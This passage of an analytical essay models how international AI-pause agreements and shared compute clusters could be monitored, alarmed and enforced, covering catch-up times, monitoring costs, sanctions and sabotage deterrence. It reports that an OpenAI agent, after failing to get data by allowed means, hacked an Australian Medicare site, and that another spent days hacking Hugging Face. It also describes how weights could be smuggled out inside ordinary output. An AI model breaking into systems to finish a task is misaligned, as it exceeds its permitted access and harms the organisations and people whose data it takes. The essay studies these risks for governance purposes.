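The follower makes progress through its own research, and by learning from what the leader has already done. Let G be the gap between the two countries when the follower resumes. Let a be the amount of the gap that its own research closes each month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up after

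T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points, a is 3.4 points and δ is 13%. The follower starts at about 16 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it could keep up that pace. But it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so catching up takes about 12 months. A paused leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

The time a follower needs to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that waits longer before cheating has more chips, so it catches up in 8.61 months if it starts after one year of the pause and in 5.74 months if it starts after two. An inspector comparing the two countries' models would see the same gap throughout. Similarly, Iran's breakout time would have shrunk if it had kept to the limit on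 its uranium stock but installed more centrifuges every year.

The leader responds by restarting its own development. Gan subtracts the delay in restarting from the catch-up time and calls the result the response window, which is the time inspectors have to discover the cheating. In the timing condition, this window corresponds to B − R, the latest point at which an alarm is still useful, not B − D, the time left after the alarm.

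Restarting is much easier than the responses needed against North Korea or Iran, because the leader doesn't need the approval of allies or the Security Council. But restarting doesn't stop the follower and, like the 1946 plan for nuclear plants, only lets the other side keep up.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival gets ahead gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the result is a race, so the cheat gets 1.0. When q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay if

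q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32%.

Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance is 32% when m × w is 0.383. If the window halves, inspectors must make discoveries twice as often to keep the chance at 32%.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains by pausing instead of racing. That limits m to 0.056, or an average of one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The table covers the case where the leader can restart immediately.

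| Months into the pause | Window | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs (racing pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's example of a three-year pause, cooperation is worthwhile until month 18.9, or only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the pause. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start, because the window would have to be almost 14 months.

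An agreement could also last longer if it required both countries to do the same safety research. That would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's example it extends cooperation to month 25.5. Limiting chip growth, as the LessWrong proposal would, addresses the problem more directly because that growth shortens the window. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

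### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example depends heavily on learning from the leader. If it had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, because the leader had fewer chips when it did that work. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper.

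Plan A may be closer to this case than to the main example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, both countries would raise the permitted level of AI together and everyone would have access to the resulting models. They might therefore enter the pause with equally capable AI, so a country that cheated would immediately be ahead. For such rivals, Gan asks how long it would take to build a decisive lead. If a decisive lead is the progress a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, whereas Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. If six months' progress is enough, an agreement can't start.

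### How far to trust the dates

The dates are illustrative, because Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. The claim that accumulating chips shorten the time to respond is much better supported than any particular date, since it holds whenever more chips speed up the follower's research.

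The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough for decisive success. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the three-year pause would still reach the top of the scale first, because it does research much faster than the follower. Cheating would then give the follower only a temporary lead, which matters if the follower can use it before the leader catches up.

Even successful deterrence would leave a large risk. With a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

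The threat to restart also has to be credible. In the simulation, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from the simulation, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause, and cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### If the window is only days

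A host with a finished, readable model might misuse it within hours or days of a seizure. The table applies Gan's formula to windows of that length, using the same payoffs and costs as the main example. The last column compares the cost of monitoring with the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation.

| Window | Monitoring needed, compared with a 12-month window | Cost, compared with the gain from cooperation |
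|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The same | 0.6 times |
| 4.4 months | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 week | 52 times | 30 times |
| 3 days | 120 times | 70 times |
| 1 day | 365 times | 210 times |

For a three-day window, monitoring would have to become 70 times cheaper before either country would pay for it, even if the response were immediate. If the response took longer than the misuse, no amount of monitoring would help.

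The partners would know about an open seizure at once, so the useful part of Gan's model is the delay in responding. The response would also be less effective, because restarting development can restore a lost lead in a long race but can't undo a cyberattack.

Plan A has a similar weakness if a government breaks the agreement openly. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors would trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But a government that expelled the auditors would also have the audited chips, about 66 times as many. Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips used for research doubles its speed. On that assumption, 66 times as many chips would make research about eight times as fast and cut ten years to about 15 months. This rough estimate leaves out the help the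 government would get from the models already in the data centres.

*Plan A* acknowledges a criticism of this kind from the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the chips held back from AI research to "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect them if the agreement collapsed. It suggests that another version of the plan could rely mainly on limiting chips, which would also be easier to enforce. That would slow the race after a collapse, but a government could still misuse the models in its data centres within days.

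## What inspection, alarms and sanctions can do when misuse takes days

When a host seizes a cluster openly, its partners know at once, so better monitoring gains them very little time. Whether they can prevent the misuse depends on how quickly they act and on what they arranged beforehand.

### A seizure hour by hour

Suppose three states own a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The cluster stores a finished two-terabyte model that the host can read, and the host has prepared a cyberattack. In the table, the host's times come from the earlier estimates. The partners' times are fairly optimistic assumptions, including 30 days for sanctions, which is how long the UN's automatic procedure took for Iran.

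| Time since the seizure | What the host could have done | What the partners could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Taken over the control room | Received an automatic alarm |
| 27 minutes | Copied the model to another site | Woken their ministers |
| 17 hours | Broken into a well-protected company network | Begun to consult each other |
| 24 hours | Started thousands of other attacks | Agreed to use the shut-off switch |
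| 3 days | Damaged its first targets | Carried out a strike on the site |
| 30 days | Finished a 10^26 FLOP training run, if the cluster still worked | Brought sanctions into force |

By the time the partners use the switch, a copy of the model has been outside the building for more than 23 hours. Consulting for only 12 hours would not necessarily prevent the first break-in, which takes about 17 hours, because the host could continue the attack with the copy on a few dozen chips elsewhere. To prevent the host from getting a copy out, the partners have to stop the cluster within 27 minutes.

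A later shut-off still limits the scale of the misuse, because the host can then run only as many copies as its other chips can support.

The next table compares each response with the time the host needs for different breaches.

| Breach | Time needed | Automatic pause (5 minutes) | Agreed shut-off (1 day) | Strike (3 days) | Sanctions (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying readable weights | 27 minutes | In time | Too late | Too late | Too late |
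| First cyberattack | Hours to days | In time | Probably too late | Probably too late | Too late |
| Use of a model after further training | Days to weeks | In time | In time | Perhaps | Probably too late |
| Use of a model whose training was 80% complete | 1–3 months | In time | In time | In time | Perhaps |
| Use of a new model, with code, data and staff | 3–9 months | In time | In time | In time | In time |

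Even "in time" means less for sanctions than for the other responses, because sanctions don't stop chips the host already has.

### What inspectors can do before a seizure

Periodic visits are unlikely to catch secret misuse that lasts only hours. If inspectors spend one day a month at the site, and the host misuses the cluster for 17 hours at a random time, the chance that the two overlap is

(17 + 24) / 720 = 0.057, or about 6%

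A host that knew the inspection schedule would wait until the inspectors had left to misuse the cluster. Inspectors who lived at the site would be more effective, but only until the host expelled them.

Machines could do much of the checking instead. In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, described a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. While the cluster trains or runs a model, its hardware calculates short strings from the code, data and weights. The strings don't reveal the contents, but different contents would give different strings.
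2. The host gives the strings to its partners and keeps the data.
3. Later, the host sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and jointly control.
4. Machines there check that the data matches the strings, run the agreed tests and report only whether the host kept the rules.

Security features already built into some AI chips could produce the strings, as could separate devices that record network traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to build and install, whereas new chip features would take years.

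The scheme finds breaches only after they have happened. The inspecting side wants records checked soon, but the host may prefer a long delay to protect its secrets. If the neutral data centre checked each week's records at the end of that week, it could expose a secret month-long training run before the run finished, but not a one-day cyberattack.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They expect detailed rules about what data centres compute to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They consider joint systems for detecting and responding to AI emergencies unverifiable today and only possibly verifiable in five years.

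Before a seizure, inspectors can check that the locks work. They could use the shut-off switch on randomly chosen racks, or ask the partners to combine their key shares to open a test file. If the host had secretly disabled the switch on 5% of the racks, one random test would probably miss it, but 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one disabled switch. This much testing is worthwhile because 5% of the cluster could run 156 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

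Confirming that no undeclared copies of the weights exist is harder. Inspectors can't search a whole country for a file that fits on a portable drive, so they have to monitor the routes out of the building. Measuring the amount of outgoing data isn't enough, because the host could hide pieces of the model in ordinary output. A cluster this size might produce 4 trillion tokens a day, or up to 16 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. Using 1% of that traffic, the host could smuggle out two terabytes in less than two weeks. Devices that recorded the contents as well as the amount would make this much riskier, since the host would later have to account for the data. Even then, inspectors could only confirm that no copy had left by a monitored route since monitoring began.

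Inspectors can also check what is stored on the site. Partners could require the host to encrypt or delete any finished models not in use and any saved copies of unfinished ones. A host without a readable copy of a nearly finished model could need several more months to get a usable one.

Harack and colleagues ask how much it would matter if a monitoring system checked 80% of a state's hardware perfectly and the rest not at all. They answer that it depends on the purpose of the agreement. In a 100,000-chip cluster, the 20,000 unmonitored chips would take almost five months to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, but they could run 625 copies of a model like Kimi K3 immediately. The gap might be acceptable in an agreement that limits training, but it would defeat one that limits how states use their models.

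### What an alarm is worth

In the example, the alarm takes five minutes and the partners' decision takes a day. The partners could save almost all of that time by agreeing in advance that certain signs of a takeover, such as dead cameras and forced doors, will stop the cluster automatically. But these signs can also have innocent causes.

Suppose a real seizure happens once in 50 years and a false alarm once every two years. In 50 years, the partners would receive 25 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

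1 / 26 = 0.038, or about 4%

Automatic action is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in the one real seizure exceeds the cost of acting on 25 false alarms. The table is based on assumed prices of $2 an hour to rent a chip and $30,000 to replace one.

| Automatic action | Cost per false alarm | Cost of 25 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pause 100,000 chips for a day | $4.8 million | $120 million |
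| Destroy 100,000 chips | $3 billion | $75 billion |

The misuse of a leading model could easily cause more than $120 million of damage, so an automatic pause seems worth its cost. Destroying the chips is much harder to justify. An automatic strike would be indefensible, because false alarms would lead the partners to bomb an innocent ally every two years.

These rates are invented, and there is no history of seized AI clusters to estimate real ones from. If a seizure happened only once in 500 years, the pause would have to prevent $1.2 billion of damage, which is still plausible for a very capable model.

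The partners could reduce false alarms by requiring two separate alarms within a day of each other. If each gives a false alarm once every two years and they fail independently, both would do so on the same day about

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 365 = 0.0014 times a year

or once in 730 years. About 94% of double alarms would then be real. In practice, a storm or power cut could set off both. If that happened once every 20 years, only 28% would be real, though that is still far better than 4%. The disadvantage is that the host has to silence only one of them. If each has a 90% chance of working during a seizure, the chance that both work is 81%.

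The figures are a reason to pause the cluster automatically and leave any irreversible action to governments. The cluster should stay off until enough partners agree to restart it. If the pause ended after a set time, a host could prolong the discussion until then.

Governments may still refuse to install such a mechanism. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could misuse an emergency shutdown to gain an advantage in war or industrial competition. They also warn that the mechanism might rarely be used if small groups of states could veto it, and compare this to the UN Security Council. Fixed triggers would remove the need for a vote, but anyone who could fake the signs of a takeover could then shut down the cluster.

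A seizure might not trigger an alarm. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A secret order to the cluster's operator would not require breaking in or disabling cameras, so the partners might spend weeks arguing about whether a seizure had taken place.

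### The Medicare breach

Even if the partners know immediately that the host has taken the cluster, they may not know whom the host is attacking with it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The break-in took about an hour, and the Australian government learned of it almost three months later.

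OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, it hacked the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

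| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

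OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it. OpenAI waited about four weeks before writing to an address meant for security tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The government made the breach public two days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially said it had happened on 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the documents released in November give the June date.

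Only nine of the 92 days passed between the email and the news reaching the prime minister's office, so faster procedures in Canberra would have made little difference to the total delay. The government now plans to penalise AI companies that fail to report such incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Penalties could shorten the weeks between discovery and notification, but not the time a company takes to discover the breach.

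OpenAI was also slow to notice that another of its agents had spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

People would notice an attack that cut off their electricity much sooner than they noticed the Medicare breach, which did little direct damage. But data theft and preparations for a later attack can stay hidden for months. OpenAI at least had the agent's records and eventually reported what it found. A host that had seized a cluster would control the records and have strong reasons to hide them, even if it faced a fine. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about governments, noting that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret.

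Partners should therefore treat the seizure itself as a warning to defend their own networks. They could agree in advance to bring in extra security staff and disconnect the most important industrial controls from the internet within a few hours. These measures don't require access to the cluster or proof of an attack, and they would do less harm than a strike if the alarm were false.

### When late sanctions still deter

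Sanctions can influence the host before a seizure, even if they would arrive too late to stop the first misuse. Let G be what the host expects to gain, L what sanctions would cost it in total, and p the probability that its partners impose them and keep them in place. A host that compares gains and losses in this way will hold back if

p × L > G

Suppose sanctions would cost the host $30 billion a year for five years, and the host thinks there is a 50% chance that its partners would impose them and keep them in place for all five years. Its expected loss is $75 billion. Starting the sanctions three months later would reduce that to about $73 billion, if the host discounts future losses by 10% a year. With no delay but a 20% chance, the expected loss would be $30 billion.

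A delay in imposing sanctions therefore matters much less than doubt about whether they will be imposed. After the long disagreements over North Korea and Iran, a host could reasonably doubt that its partners would act together. Agreeing on sanctions in advance would help mainly by raising p, the probability of sanctions.

The condition is much harder to meet if the seizure could give the host lasting power. Let w be the chance that the host becomes strong enough to ignore the sanctions or force its partners to lift them. The condition becomes

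p × (1 − w) × L > G

With w at 60%, the expected loss in the example falls from $75 billion to $30 billion. G would also be far larger, because the host would hope for military or political dominance as well as money. Sanctions will not deter the host's leaders if they believe, even wrongly, that the model will make them unbeatable.

Partners can make the loss more certain by keeping some of the host's property where the host can't seize it. Harack and colleagues suggest that states put part of their computing power in neutral data centres, so that a state leaving the agreement would lose access to it. The states could gradually move more chips there, in step with each other. If a host had $40 billion worth of chips abroad and a 90% chance of losing them, its expected loss would rise by $36 billion. The host would also lose them immediately.

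After a seizure, sanctions can limit what the host does later. If the host can't buy new chips or spare parts and 5% of its chips fail each year, it will still have 86% of them after three years. The ban on new chips matters more than the lack of repairs. The largest AI site has been doubling in computing power every seven months, and at that rate it would have about 35 times as much after three years. A host that had seized a cluster as large as the leading one would by then be far behind in training new models, unless it could smuggle chips or make its own.

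Sanctions could be hard to end because a host that gave back the cluster couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy of the model's weights. Under the 2015 deal, by contrast, Iran could ship its enriched uranium abroad, and inspectors could measure what remained. If the partners demanded proof of deletion before lifting sanctions, the host would have little reason to cooperate, but lifting them without proof would let it regain its trade and keep the model.

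### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Brookings notes that large clusters can go offline if an attacker disables their cooling systems, transformers or generators. Stronger buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

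Amazon's Bahrain operation was still effectively offline in mid-September because of the damage, and the company had concluded that it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three groups of data centres in the United Arab Emirates (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Similar damage to a seized cluster would probably end any training run there.

But most of Amazon's customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. A host could also copy model weights long before any strike and use them elsewhere.

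Iran could act quickly because it was already at war and had drones within range. Partners at peace with the host would first have to decide to start a war, perhaps while their own engineers were still at the data centre. Forethought's proposal has the United States as the main host, and it is hard to imagine the Netherlands or Japan bombing an American data centre.

Partners could destroy the equipment without a military attack if they built the means into the site. For neutral data centres that check sensitive data, Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that can store information. Doing so could take minutes instead of days, though a false alarm would be very expensive. A host planning a seizure would also try to disable the mechanism first.

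### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between AI powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they feared the state would control the AI or lose control of it.

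A rival could escalate in stages, beginning by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack the cooling or power systems. It would physically attack data centres only if cyberattacks failed, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would probably be unnecessary. As a further step, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

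Their case depends on data centres being easier to attack than to defend. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still reach it. To prevent sabotage from growing into a wider war, they want governments to make the stages of escalation clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project without attacking it.

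Critics doubt that governments would carry out the threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival, which might retaliate massively. The best time to attack is early, before the rival's project has enough chips, but that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. If governments wait for better evidence, they will have more sites to destroy and less time to do it.

Another objection is that the target could recover. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it but spares the supply of new chips. The country would return to its previous level in about 11 months. It could also give most of the surviving chips to one developer. If that developer had 20% of the country's computing power before the attack and received nine-tenths of what was left, it would have 9% of the original total, a loss of 55% of its own computing power instead of 90%. Attacking chip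 factories as well would slow the recovery, but it would also widen the war.

These objections are weaker when the target is a single seized cluster. The partners know where it is, and their engineers may have helped design its cooling and software, so it would be easier to sabotage than a foreign project. The seizure also gives them a clear event to respond to. If the host has few other chips, losing the cluster could delay its training plans by years. The objections remain strong when the host has many large data centres of its own, as the United States does.

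The proposal is most convincing as a way to prevent training, because a run takes weeks or months and small errors can ruin it without anyone knowing the cause. It offers much less protection once a finished model has left the site, because an attacker can't corrupt or bomb a copy it can't find. The critics' calculations about replacing chips don't address that case either. The attacker could reduce the number of copies running by attacking the host's other data centres, but stopping every copy would still require finding the last few dozen chips.
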